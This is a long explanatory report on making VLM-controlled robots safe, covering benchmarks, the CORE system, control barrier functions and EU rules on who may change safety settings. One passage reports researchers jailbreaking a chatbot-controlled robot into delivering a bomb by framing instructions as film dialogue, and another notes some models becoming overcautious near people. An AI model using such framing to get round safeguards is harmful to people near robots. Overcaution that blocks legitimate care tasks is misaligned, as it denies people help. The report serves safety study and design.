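The models, including the leading ones of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1), violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of the tasks. When these three read a description of a dangerous situation, they identified the most likely type of injury about 92% of the time. They had much more trouble telling from a picture whether a particular object broke a particular rule.

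The models had the most trouble with limits on the gripper. In one task, the gripper was a simple clamp, and the robot wasn't allowed to lift anything so unbalanced that it would twist out of the clamp. All three leading models chose unsafe places to grasp the object.

Some violations had little to do with physics. In one example, a Google model was given a rule against touching anything hot from friction and asked to point to the objects it could safely handle. It correctly identified the smoking section of a climbing rope as the part to avoid, but misread the request and pointed to it. A robot acting on that answer would have grabbed the hot section of rope.

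Giving the models more time to reason generally reduced violations, especially in the smaller ones. This is useful because a robot may need a small, fast model that can run without an internet connection. But reasoning takes time, and the GPT models didn't consistently improve when their reasoning effort was raised from medium to high.

Further training helped more. The researchers trained one of Google's earlier planning models on 200 examples to work through three steps: list the objects, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty, to penalise answers that broke the rule. The resulting model had the lowest violation rate of the models they compared, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

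The training had no significant effect on how accurately the model pointed, which suggests that it did not avoid violations just by pointing to nothing. The training examples came from the same process as the test, so the gain may be smaller in a real workshop. An integrator could plausibly collect 200 examples for one robot and its tools, so if the gain does carry over, a site could teach a model the site's most important limits instead of relying on the prompt alone.

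### Newer models do much better

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released in July 2026, follows written limits far more reliably than the models in that study. Google tested it on two safety benchmarks. One measures whether the model keeps to physical constraints, and the other whether it notices people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the scores from Google's chart:

| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
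|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

With the release of ER 1.6 in April 2026, Google's score for following safety instructions had more than doubled in under four months. Two general-purpose models also scored above 90%, which suggests that models no longer need robot-specific training to follow rules of this kind.

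Google doesn't make clear whether the first benchmark uses the ASIMOV-2.0 tasks. ER 1.6 failed about 53% of the time, within the range Jindal and colleagues found, so the tests may well be similar. If they are, the best violation rate has fallen from 38.6% to about 2%.

The 93% score for noticing people is impressive for a VLM but far too low for a protective stop. If a factory worker approached the robot 40 times a shift, and all of the model's errors were failures to notice someone, the model would miss the worker nearly three times a shift. A factory's protective stop at the default performance level has less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

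The model may also be too slow. Utomo notes that the version of ER 2 for live video accepts only one image per second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second could cover the whole metre between images. The robot therefore still needs an ordinary safety scanner that works without the model. The VLM is more useful for things a scanner can't detect, such as whether the person is a child or is carrying hot coffee.

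In Google's tests, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume by itself once the area was clear. Restarting automatically would be convenient in a warehouse, where people walk past all day. In a home it may be a mistake, because a toddler who has just left the camera's view could be behind the robot's legs. So even a model that follows its instructions perfectly can do the wrong thing if they were written for a different place.

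With ER 2, Google DeepMind also introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark. It tests a VLM that directs a VLA, which produces the robot's movements. According to Parada, it measures whether the VLM refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Google's launch posts don't include scores for this benchmark.

Asking for help could be particularly valuable where site rules are incomplete. If a delivery robot doesn't know whether it may enter a patient's room and can't work out the local rule by itself, it can ask a nurse. But a robot that stopped to ask at every door would be very safe and deliver lunches late, so a score for caution means little without a score for task completion.

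### Following rules while acting

A robot can also give the right answer on a test and then do something harmful. *LEASH* (November 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a broader safety benchmark for robots controlled by foundation models. Across six models, the rate of harm ranged from about 9% to 77%. These figures aren't comparable with Google's because the tests are different, but even the best model's 9% is a good reason not to treat a score of 97.9% on a test of following instructions as a measure of how safely a robot acts.

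Some of the models also became too cautious when people were present, which would rule them out for a job like helping a patient out of bed.

The proposed remedy is a separate safety layer that can work with nearly any model. The planner and three later checkpoints all apply the same safety policy, much as AutoRT used its constitution both to propose tasks and to filter them. Repeating the check makes sense because a mistake then has to get past several checkpoints. But if the policy is wrong for the site, every checkpoint will apply the wrong rule.

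For this reason, a model's good score can't show what a robot should do in a particular building. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, give the example of a care-home resident who asks a robot for their insulin. The robot may be able to fetch it, but if giving out medicine is outside its job there, it should politely decline and tell a nurse. In a private home, fetching insulin might be the robot's job.

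Eide and Holt propose testing the model, then the complete robot, and then authorising that robot for one type of task at one site. They work for Wybe Labs, which drew up the proposal's certification and authorisation schemes, so they have an interest in more certification. Still, they are right that a robot being able to do something doesn't mean it is permitted to do it.

Their suggested pass mark for the model seems too low, though. For a robot that delivers meals in a care home, they would allow a supervised trial if the model violated fewer than 15% of its constraints in a suitable test. If the robot delivered 30 meals per round, with one relevant rule for each, a model just under that limit could break a rule four or five times per round. A supervisor would have to catch every violation, and some residents may be too frail to get out of the robot's way.

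## Can a robot work out the local rules for itself?

People can't write rules in advance for every hazard at a site, such as a puddle that appeared ten minutes ago. A robot that could infer such rules from what it sees would need much less preparation for each site. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that does this for mobile robots. CORE starts with general safety guidance, but no map and no list of the site's hazards.

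### From a picture to a boundary on the floor

A hospital robot that only avoids obstacles would steer round a wet-floor sign and drive through the puddle. CORE uses three steps to keep the robot out of the puddle.

First, a VLM looks at the camera image and lists what matters for safety. Its prompt describes five broad categories, such as objects that imply danger nearby and surfaces meant for travel, but doesn't mention wet-floor signs or any other particular hazard. The VLM has to express its conclusions with four operators:

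- **ON** a surface, such as a floor (safe) or a lawn (unsafe)
- **NEAR** a solid object that the robot could hit
- **AROUND** something that needs a buffer, such as a warning sign or a person
- **BETWEEN** objects that close off an area, such as a line of traffic cones

In the corridor, a good answer would be that ON(floor) is safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) is unsafe.

Second, another model finds the pixels that belong to the floor and the sign. The software widens the sign's outline to include the area around it, cuts the widened shape out of the safe area, and uses depth readings to project the result onto a grid of 20-centimetre squares on the floor. A square counts as safe if at least half of the readings in it are safe.

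Third, a control barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe squares.

The programmers put the purpose of the rules in the prompt, and the VLM chooses the function on the spot. The buffer size is set more crudely. The software widens every outline by the same number of pixels, but a pixel covers more than twice as much width at seven metres as at three, so the size of the buffer depends partly on how far away the robot was when it saw the sign.

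### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h(x), measures how far the robot's state x is from being unsafe. In CORE, it is the distance in metres to the edge of the safe area, which is positive inside and negative outside. A robot that starts inside will stay there if its motion always satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is how fast the distance is changing, and α is a function that equals zero at the edge and increases with h. Ravichandran and colleagues used α(h) = 0.25h, so each second the robot may close at most a quarter of its remaining distance to the edge. It may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, at up to 0.1 metres per second from 0.4 metres away, and not at all once it reaches the edge. They limited the robot to 0.35 metres per second, so the barrier would start to slow it about 1.4 metres from the edge. The robot can still move parallel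 to the edge at full speed.

The robot's ordinary controller, which ignores the sign, outputs a velocity, u_nom. CORE then selects the velocity u that minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖² while satisfying the inequality. If u_nom already satisfies the inequality, CORE does not change it. If the robot is heading diagonally towards the sign, CORE removes only the excess speed in the sign's direction.

Sinha and colleagues thought it infeasible to list every unsafe situation in advance. CORE doesn't need a complete list because it redraws the unsafe area as the robot moves. The inequality then keeps the robot out of that area, as long as the boundary doesn't suddenly jump past the robot and the engineers have modelled the robot's motion accurately. But the inequality can't guarantee that the boundary is in the right place. CORE also assumes that standing still is always an option, but a delivery robot in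 front of a fire exit needs to move out of the way.

### Sixty trials

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six tasks, the ordinary controller tried to take the robot somewhere it shouldn't go:

- into an area behind a line of cones
- within a metre of a working forklift
- into the area around a wet-floor sign
- too close to a person
- over a kerb instead of up the ramp
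- across a lawn

In six other tasks, the planned route was safe, so the right response was not to interfere. Each method did every task five times, for a total of 60 trials.

| Where the rules came from | Unsafe tasks prevented | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct site rules, given in advance | 96.6% (29 of 30) | 100% |
| CORE | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 96.6% (29 of 30) |
| Generic rules, written without seeing the site | 16.6% (5 of 30) | 93.3% (28 of 30) |
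| Obstacle avoidance alone | 0% | 100% |

Correct site rules did best and generic ones did badly. CORE came within one unsafe trial of the correct rules, which is too close to tell which is better. There were only 30 unsafe trials, covering six kinds of danger. Even if all 30 were independent, a score of 28 out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 78% to 99%.

The gap between 28 and 5 is too large to be luck, but it is better evidence against vague rules than against general ones. The generic rules came from a language model that had the same instructions as CORE's VLM but had to write its rules before the robot set off. It wrote rules like "avoid hazard indicators", which worked only in obvious cases, such as prominent warning signs. A safety officer who had never visited the hospital could still have written "keep away from wet-floor signs, traffic cones and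 forklifts", and that list would probably have prevented several of the unsafe tasks.

In one of the five trials with the wet-floor sign, CORE's VLM listed a bin and a table as obstacles but missed the sign, which was visible in the image. Some other failures came from depth-reading errors, which put nonexistent obstacles on the grid and blocked a safe route.

Ravichandran and colleagues also tested CORE on a real Spot robot in a laboratory. It succeeded in 13 of the 15 unsafe trials and 13 of the 15 safe ones, or 86.6% overall. Obstacle avoidance alone again prevented none of the unsafe tasks. Most of CORE's failures came from misidentifying an object or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and only one came from an overcautious rule. As in the earlier tests of written rules, working out the rule was easier than applying it to a real scene.

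Because correct site rules did so well, it makes sense to let people correct the robot when it misses something. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, by Santos, Li and colleagues, describes a system that lets someone tell a robot about a coffee spill or an area behind caution tape while it is working, and then updates the robot's safety controller. Someone has to notice the spill, but they don't need to have predicted it.

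### The 90% guarantee

Ravichandran and colleagues calculated that CORE should complete at least 90% of its journeys without entering an unsafe area. At 0.35 metres per second, the robot takes 11.4 seconds to reach a hazard 4 metres away, and they assumed that the VLM gets three looks at the hazard in that time. If each look has a 75% chance of finding the hazard, and the looks are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Their full calculation is more cautious, so the guaranteed success rate is only 90%.

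The assumption that the looks are independent is generous, because the VLM could miss a sign in an unfamiliar style every time. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee would fall to 75% if all the misses were of this kind. They also assumed that each look takes about 3 seconds. At the 4.1 seconds they measured elsewhere, the robot would have time for only two complete looks.

Even a true 90% guarantee would be poor for a safety function. A hospital robot that made 50 trips a day could enter an unsafe area on five of them and still meet it.

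### How far a person walks during one judgement

A delay of 4.1 seconds hardly matters for a wet-floor sign, because the sign stays where it is and the robot moves only 1.4 metres in that time. But a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers:

1.6 × 4.1 ≈ 6.6 metres

CORE ignores depth readings from closer than 3 metres, because nearby objects block the view, and readings from beyond 7 metres, because they are unreliable. If someone 7 metres away walked straight towards the robot, they would be about 40 centimetres from it by the time the VLM determined that the robot should give them space. Mapping that result onto the floor takes another 0.75 seconds on average, by which time they would have reached the robot. This is another reason to leave the separation distance to an ordinary scanner.

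A smaller version of the same VLM took 2.2 seconds, but it was less accurate. In a test on 100 images, it identified unsafe areas correctly 67% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger one. Making the larger model answer without explaining its reasoning cut the delay to 2.8 seconds and the score to 77%. Slower models weren't always more accurate. One took 26.6 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 43 metres, and scored 73%.

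*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) shortens the delay by using a small VLM to produce only a single score from each camera image. The score, from 0 to 1, represents how strongly the robot should yield to what is ahead. The software calculates it from the probabilities the VLM assigns to each possible digit, so it doesn't have to wait for a full written answer. This takes 0.158 seconds on average, in which time a person walks about 25 centimetres. The controller adjusts the robot's motion 60 times a second without waiting for the VLM. A higher score lowers α, which makes the robot approach more slowly.

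In simulation, this robot stayed 40 centimetres further from a person than from a harmless object of the same size in the same place. Its path round the object was 1.4% longer than without the VLM, whereas a robot that was similarly cautious about everything took a path 5% longer.

The score can only make the robot more cautious than its geometric limit requires, so a bad score can't make the robot break that limit. But if the latest score is more than 1.8 seconds old, the robot goes back to treating people and boxes alike. It would be safer to treat every box as a person until the VLM is working again. A single score also can't express a rule like "don't go between the cones", so this method is faster than CORE partly because it does a simpler job.

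### When a flat ban beats judgement

A site could avoid relying on the robot's judgement by banning some requests altogether, such as any request to carry a knife. The ban prevents every accident of that kind, but it also stops the robot from doing useful work. Which is better depends on five quantities:

- **q** is the share of requests that are unsafe.
- **m** is the miss rate, or how often the robot goes ahead with an unsafe request.
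- **f** is the false-alarm rate, or how often it refuses a safe one.
- **H** is the harm from carrying out an unsafe request.
- **B** is the benefit lost by refusing a safe one.

With a ban, the robot refuses every safe request, which costs (1 − q)B per request on average. If it uses its judgement, it does harm when it misses a danger and loses the benefit when it raises a false alarm, for an average cost of qmH + (1 − q)fB. The ban is therefore better when:

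qmH + (1 − q)fB > (1 − q)B

Subtracting (1 − q)fB from both sides gives:

qmH > (1 − q)(1 − f)B

CORE's simulated trials suggest values of 2/30 for m and 1/30 for f. With these values, if 1% of requests are unsafe, a ban is better when the harm is more than about 1,400 times the benefit. If a request saves someone a minute, the harm would have to be worse than losing about 24 hours. A ban is therefore certainly better when the harm is a lost finger, but probably not when it is a small cut.

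These numbers are only an illustration. The 1% is invented, and CORE's trials tested where a robot may drive, not what it may carry. The miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on two failures, and plausible values for it would put the threshold anywhere from about 430 to 12,000.

The share of unsafe requests matters just as much. If one request in 100,000 is unsafe, the harm has to be about 1.45 million times the benefit to justify a ban, or nearly three years lost for each minute saved. So it could make sense to ban a robot from carrying knives in a home with toddlers but not in a factory, even if its judgement were equally good in both.

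Less accurate models make bans more attractive. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) showed 11 vision-language models images of a robot arm and asked whether it had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the violations and correctly cleared 95.2% of the other images. At those rates, if 1% of requests are unsafe, a ban is better once the harm exceeds about 220 times the benefit. Google's newer ER 2 follows safety instructions about twice as reliably, so it would presumably do better on this test.

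The inequality assumes that a ban always works, but a robot that is forbidden to carry knives still has to recognise a knife to obey the ban. The inequality also leaves out the option of asking a person, which is often better than either a ban or a guess if someone suitable is nearby.

### Separate layers or one safe model?

CORE separates the VLM that proposes the rules from the controller that enforces them. The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) argues that robots running on foundation models need separate safety layers that the model can't bypass. It proposes two gates. A decision gate checks each plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate checks every movement command, whatever plan it came from, and can change or block it.

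The action gate can't check whether a plan is sensible, and the decision gate is too slow to prevent a collision, so neither can replace the other.

The gates also have to work together. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A decision gate with a simple rule about hot things near children might make the robot stop with the pan still in its hands. Kim and colleagues would instead have the system convert the hazard into a distance to keep from the child, such as 1 metre instead of the usual 0.3. The action gate would then slow the robot down and steer it to a counter further away. This approach sensibly changes a setting without changing the rule's purpose, but 1 metre is probably too little. By the earlier calculation, even a slow robot needs 1.28 metres to stop in time for a walking adult.

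The main alternative is to train the robot's own model to be safe. A model that has learned about a hazard can plan a way round it, whereas a filter may only hold the robot back. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a training method that reduced a measure of unsafe behaviour across five benchmarks by an average of 57% compared with the best earlier method. It also raised the task completion rate by 13 percentage points.

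Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but they object that if the model meets a hazard it hasn't learned about, nothing stops its mistake from reaching the motors. Serious accidents are rare, so the training data contains few of them. *ShieldVLA* has this problem too, because the model needs enough experience close to the limits of safety, which is hard to get where unsafe events are very rare.

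People can also prompt a model to act against its training. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes how researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver a bomb by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. The dialogue can't mislead an action gate that never receives it, though the gate might not recognise the bomb either.

The most useful evidence is from *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which tested both approaches on a real robot arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the way. After training on ordinary demonstrations, both VLAs tested hit the obstacle in every trial.

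Adding a filter based on a control barrier function stopped all the collisions, but the arm completed only 5% to 40% of its tasks. The filter kept pushing the arm into positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered, and the VLA didn't recover. The researchers then trained the models on the same number of demonstrations, but varied the movements more, such as by approaching from the left or the right. With the filter still on, the arm completed 65% to 90% of its tasks without a collision.

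They also tested one of the retrained models with the filter off. It avoided the obstacle in 65% to 80% of trials with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones, so the arm needed both the filter to be safe and the training to be useful. The filter's task was fairly easy, though, because it accounted for only the gripper and the obstacle. It wouldn't have stopped other parts of the arm, such as the elbow, from hitting something.

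Sinha and colleagues warn that when separate layers represent the world differently or fall out of sync, the robot may do something unsafe that neither layer would have done alone. They leave open whether one method could eventually handle both physical and semantic safety. They also point out that a robot that can do almost anything may need equally general guardrails.

Tabbara and colleagues trained a single, more general filter that takes a rule in ordinary language, such as "avoid the milk box". When a simulated robot moved a block with one or two objects to avoid, it hit one of them in 76% of trials without a filter, 56% with a separate filter for each object, and 46% with the general filter. When it wiped a surface, it had collisions in 72% of trials with the general filter and 58% with the separate ones. In another test of the general filter, swapping the objects for unfamiliar ones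 raised the collision rate from 26% to 52%. One general filter can sometimes match several specialised ones, but none of these filters is good enough to protect a person.

A second layer also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the robot's model and the decision gate each miss 5% of dangers. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of dangers will get past both. If they miss the same dangers, the figure stays at 5%. Kim and colleagues recognise that models from different companies may make the same mistakes, because they may have learned from much of the same data.

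The case for an action gate is therefore stronger than for a decision gate. An action gate can use sensors and equations that share nothing with the robot's model, while a decision gate usually needs another model with similar weaknesses. A decision gate is still worth having, since even a partly independent check will catch some mistakes. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also recommend layers of protection. According to Penn Engineering, they would combine written rules, checks at several stages and safety training, which seems wiser than choosing between them.

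None of these layers can verify that a sign in the corridor is genuine. If a robot infers its rules from what it sees, anyone who can rearrange the scene can change the rules. A prankster could close a corridor to CORE with traffic cones, and a cleaner who removes the wet-floor sign too early would open the corridor while the floor was still wet.

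## Who sets each rule, and who may change it?

Most safety rules should not be easy to change, and whoever changes one should understand the hazard it guards against. But no single party knows all the hazards of a general-purpose robot.

### Five parties and one robot

A warehouse might use a wheeled, two-armed robot to move boxes, controlled by a model like Gemini Robotics On-Device 2. Google DeepMind tested that model on specific robots, measuring how often they collided, how well they moved and how they coped with unfamiliar conditions. It therefore knows more than anyone else about how the model fails, but almost nothing about the warehouse. Mobile platforms are also outside the scope it set for the model, so someone else has to assess the risks of the robot driving around.

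Google DeepMind recommends further layers of safety: a separate reasoning model to handle semantic safety, low-level controllers to handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. Google offers a reasoning model, but the robot maker and the integrator usually have to supply the rest.

On its safety page, Google DeepMind compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack stops most accidents. This works only if somebody supplies every layer. The company leaves the customer responsible for safe use, and the customer may not realise that a layer is missing.

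| | What they know best | What they can set |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | How the model behaves on the robots it has tested | Training, built-in refusals, permitted uses |
| **Robot maker** | Weight, strength, stopping distance, likely faults | Hardware limits, top speed, which settings need a password |
| **Integrator** | Tools, loads, floor plan | Working speed, stopping distances, guards |
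| **Deployer** | Who is there, and when | No-go areas, working hours, who may give orders |
| **User** | What is happening right now | The task, and when to stop |

A developer can also ban whole categories of use, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a powerful customer may not accept such a ban.

A sensible arrangement is to let each party tighten the limits it receives but not loosen them. The robot's speed limit is then the lowest that anyone has set:

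v = min(v_maker, v_integrator, v_deployer, v_user)

If the maker allows a robot to move at up to 1.5 metres per second, the integrator 0.8 and the deployer 0.5, a user can't make it go faster than 0.5. The deployer can later raise its own limit, but only to 0.8.

This fails when a lower number isn't safer. Suppose the maker of a patient lift requires a grip of at least 60 newtons to hold the sling, and a cautious ward manager sets a maximum of 40. No grip satisfies both limits, so the lift should not start until the maker and the manager have resolved the conflict.

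Rules written in ordinary language are even harder to classify as stricter or looser. "Never leave a resident alone" looks like an extra precaution, but it could keep a robot standing in a doorway during a fire.

### How a factory locks a setting

According to Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment*, for example, someone must assess the risks of an application that uses the company's robot arms before powering it on for the first time. As part of this assessment, they choose the safety configuration, which includes limits on speed and force. A password then keeps other people from changing it.

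To reveal changes made by someone who knows the password, the arm has a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings. In a simplified version, you could write a speed limit of 250 mm/s and a force limit of 140 newtons as one number, 250140, then divide it by 97 and keep the remainder, 74. If someone raises the speed limit to 500 mm/s, the number becomes 500140 and the remainder becomes 8. An inspector who wrote down 74 last year can then see that something has changed. About one change in 97 would leave the remainder the same, so real checksums are longer.

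Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* describes an add-on that lets separate hardware monitor the code, because changed settings could make an installation fail a compliance audit. ABB's *Protection against unintended modifications* describes a similar method for safety controllers, in which any change to the safety program generates a new check number.

Outside monitoring is useful because a robot's own screen can be wrong. Universal Robots warned customers in its *Safety Notice* of 24 March 2026 that some communication services kept running on its controllers even when the screen showed them as disabled.

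A checksum also depends only on the settings, so it stays the same if an arm moves from packing tissues to passing hot bolts. SafeWork NSW, the workplace regulator in New South Wales, recommends a new risk assessment whenever a collaborative robot enters a new workspace or someone alters the existing one (*Guidelines for safe collaborative robot design and implementation*).

### Can anyone lock a prompt?

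A robot constitution is text, so a site can protect it with a password too. Instead of a simple checksum, the site could use a cryptographic hash, a longer code that is practically impossible to forge and would change if someone edited even a comma.

But the same text can lead to different behaviour in a different model. In Sermanet and colleagues' tests, for example, Asimov's laws lowered one model's score and raised another's. The hash would therefore have to cover the constitution, the model and any other standing instructions. This is possible if the model runs on the robot. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the site has to trust the supplier about which version the robot is using.

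Unlike a speed limit, a written rule can also fail without anyone changing it, because a user might persuade the model to break it. Checking the constitution's hash would not detect this failure, since the text would be the same.

Updates are another problem, because an AI company could update a model over the air at a thousand sites in one night. Universal Robots, by contrast, tells customers in *Secure setup of UR cobots* to install new software from a USB drive and then verify their programs.

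Suppose a site keeps n test instructions and runs them after each update. If the new model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the site needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. A care home won't write that many, but a supplier could write them and run them in simulation.

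The same method is impractical for a protective stop. At the default performance level, a dangerous failure may happen at most once per million hours, so every update would require a test of 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one robot. The protective stop should therefore be in a separate controller that the update can't change. The model can then change every month while the checksum on the speed and force limits stays the same.

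Sites should also be able to delay an update to the model or go back to the previous version. Delay has risks, because updates often fix security holes. Suppliers could reduce these risks by releasing security fixes separately from new models.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the EU, some of this is about to become law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its essential health and safety requirements are mostly purposes and functions, and manufacturers get many of the numbers from standards like ISO 10218. Several of the requirements concern who may change what:

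- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine itself, even while it is learning, may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not.
- It must be able to keep a log of those interventions, and of new versions of its safety software, for five years after each upload.
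- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If it has software-based safety systems, it must keep data on their decisions for a year.

The first requirement is close to the rule that anyone may tighten a limit, since an operator can still slow a robot down. The last requirement is hard to apply to a general-purpose robot, because doing whatever the user asks is hardly a defined task.

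Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. If a safety function relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. A light curtain doesn't need this if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. The Regulation's main list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale counts. Either way, robot makers have a good reason to use ordinary scanners and controllers for safety functions.

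The European Union excludes weapons from the Regulation, along with machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The military and police exemption depends on the machine's design, not its buyer, so an ordinary warehouse robot has to comply even if an army buys it. The Regulation also excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. This exclusion clearly covers washing machines, but it is less clear whether it covers a humanoid robot that loads them.

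### Substantial modification

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer. They have to assess the modified machine, document it and declare that it complies. A modification is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, once the machine is on the market or in service.
- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
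- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A manufacturer's own updates will often fail the second condition. The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), states in its explanatory paragraphs that the original risk assessment should address future software updates that the manufacturer foresees. This is reasonable if the manufacturer has worked out what an update could do, but a manufacturer that has written only that the AI will improve over time has not assessed the update it foresees.

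The fourth condition excludes many changes that matter. If a site edits a robot's constitution so that the robot starts serving soup, the change creates a risk of scalding. A lid on the bowl may be enough to deal with that risk, and a lid doesn't involve the safety control system. In that case the change is not substantial, so nobody takes on the manufacturer's duties because of it.

### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

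The AI Act would have added a second set of duties for AI used as a safety component in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery into a part of the Act where only a few articles apply. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should no longer face two assessments, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

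The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which leaves the following timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses that the AI Act lists, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

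The European Union also rewrote the definition of a safety component. The new definition includes AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety, and excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. If a mistake by a robot's VLM could put a knife in a child's hand, the VLM is probably a safety component, even if the robot's maker describes it as a convenience that saves people a trip to the kitchen.

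This makes it high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment. A robot that uses its VLM to plan and an ordinary scanner to stop might not need one.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of AI Act requirements that the Commission must carry over. They include risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and serious incident reporting. The list omits Article 25, which requires a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. It also omits Article 26, on the duties of deployers.

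The omission of Article 25 is serious for robots that run on foundation models, because the robot maker can't do a proper risk assessment without the developer's knowledge of how the model fails. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models may require some documentation. A large robot maker can negotiate for more, but a small one may have only a published fact sheet.

### Who pays after an accident?

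The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the cause was still under its control, such as a bad update or a missing security fix. The supplier of a defective component, such as an AI model, can also be liable, and so can anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control. For machinery, the Machinery Regulation defines what counts as a substantial modification.

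This mostly puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the accident. Proving what happened may be harder. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, but an injured person generally has three years to sue, while the Machinery Regulation requires a robot to keep data on its safety decisions for only one year. That data is kept solely to show the authorities that the machine complies, so it isn't clear that an injured person could use it.

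### From a warehouse to a care home

Suppose a warehouse in Lyon buys the box-moving robot in 2027 and sells it in 2030 to a care home in Lille, which wants it to carry meals.

The sale by itself doesn't require a new assessment under the Machinery Regulation, which covers second-hand machines only when they come from outside the EU. If the warehouse were in Ohio, the importer would have to make sure the robot fully complied.

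When a robot moves from a warehouse to a care home, the most important change is in the people around it. Warehouse workers know to step aside, but a resident with dementia might grab the robot's arm. Even a drastic change of this kind doesn't modify the machine, so it can't be a substantial modification.

The original manufacturer therefore doesn't have to reassess a robot it designed for warehouses. It must still act if it finds that the robot never met the requirements, and it remains responsible for its own updates. An update that suits a warehouse could be dangerous in a care home, so the new owner should at least tell the manufacturer where the robot is being used.

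An integrator then adapts the robot for its new job. Lowering its top speed from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second cuts its energy in a collision by a factor of 25. This makes the robot safer, so it isn't a substantial modification, but fitting a tall meal cabinet might be. If the base is 60 cm wide and the cabinet raises the robot's centre of mass from 50 to 90 cm, its tipping angle falls from 31 degrees to 18. If the robot then needs a wider base to stay upright, the modification is substantial, so the integrator legally becomes the manufacturer and must assess the modified robot.

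An integrator can't legally avoid this by leaving out the wider base, because the test is whether the robot needs one. But an integrator who never checks the robot's stability won't find out that the robot needs a wider base.

EU workplace law requires the care home to assess the risks to its staff. Residents aren't employees, so they depend more on national rules for care homes. The care home also has to decide who may give the robot orders, and whether a resident may send it out of their room. It should delete the warehouse's site rules. It should also change the passwords, because a former shift manager in Lyon might still be able to log in.

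The model developer's terms could prevent the whole plan. For example, Google DeepMind bans the use of Gemini Robotics ER 2 in healthcare, which could well include a care home. The warehouse accepted those terms, and the care home may never have seen them.

If a family bought the robot instead, there might be no new assessment, because under the European Union's rules a non-professional who modifies their own machine for their own use doesn't become its manufacturer. This is fair to hobbyists, but it means nobody has a duty to check whether the modified robot is safe around the family's children.

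### The United States and China

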